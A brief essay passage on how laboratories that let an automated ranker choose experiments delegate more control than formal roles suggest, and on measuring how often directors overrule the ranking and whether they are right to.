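The boundary is less firm than these accounts suggest, because choosing hundreds of experiments within a problem can determine which parts of it get studied. A director who approves the top-ranked proposal every week has also delegated more than their formal role suggests. A laboratory could measure this by recording how often its directors overrule the ranking. To learn whether they are right to overrule it, the laboratory would occasionally have to run both the director's choice and the ranker's.
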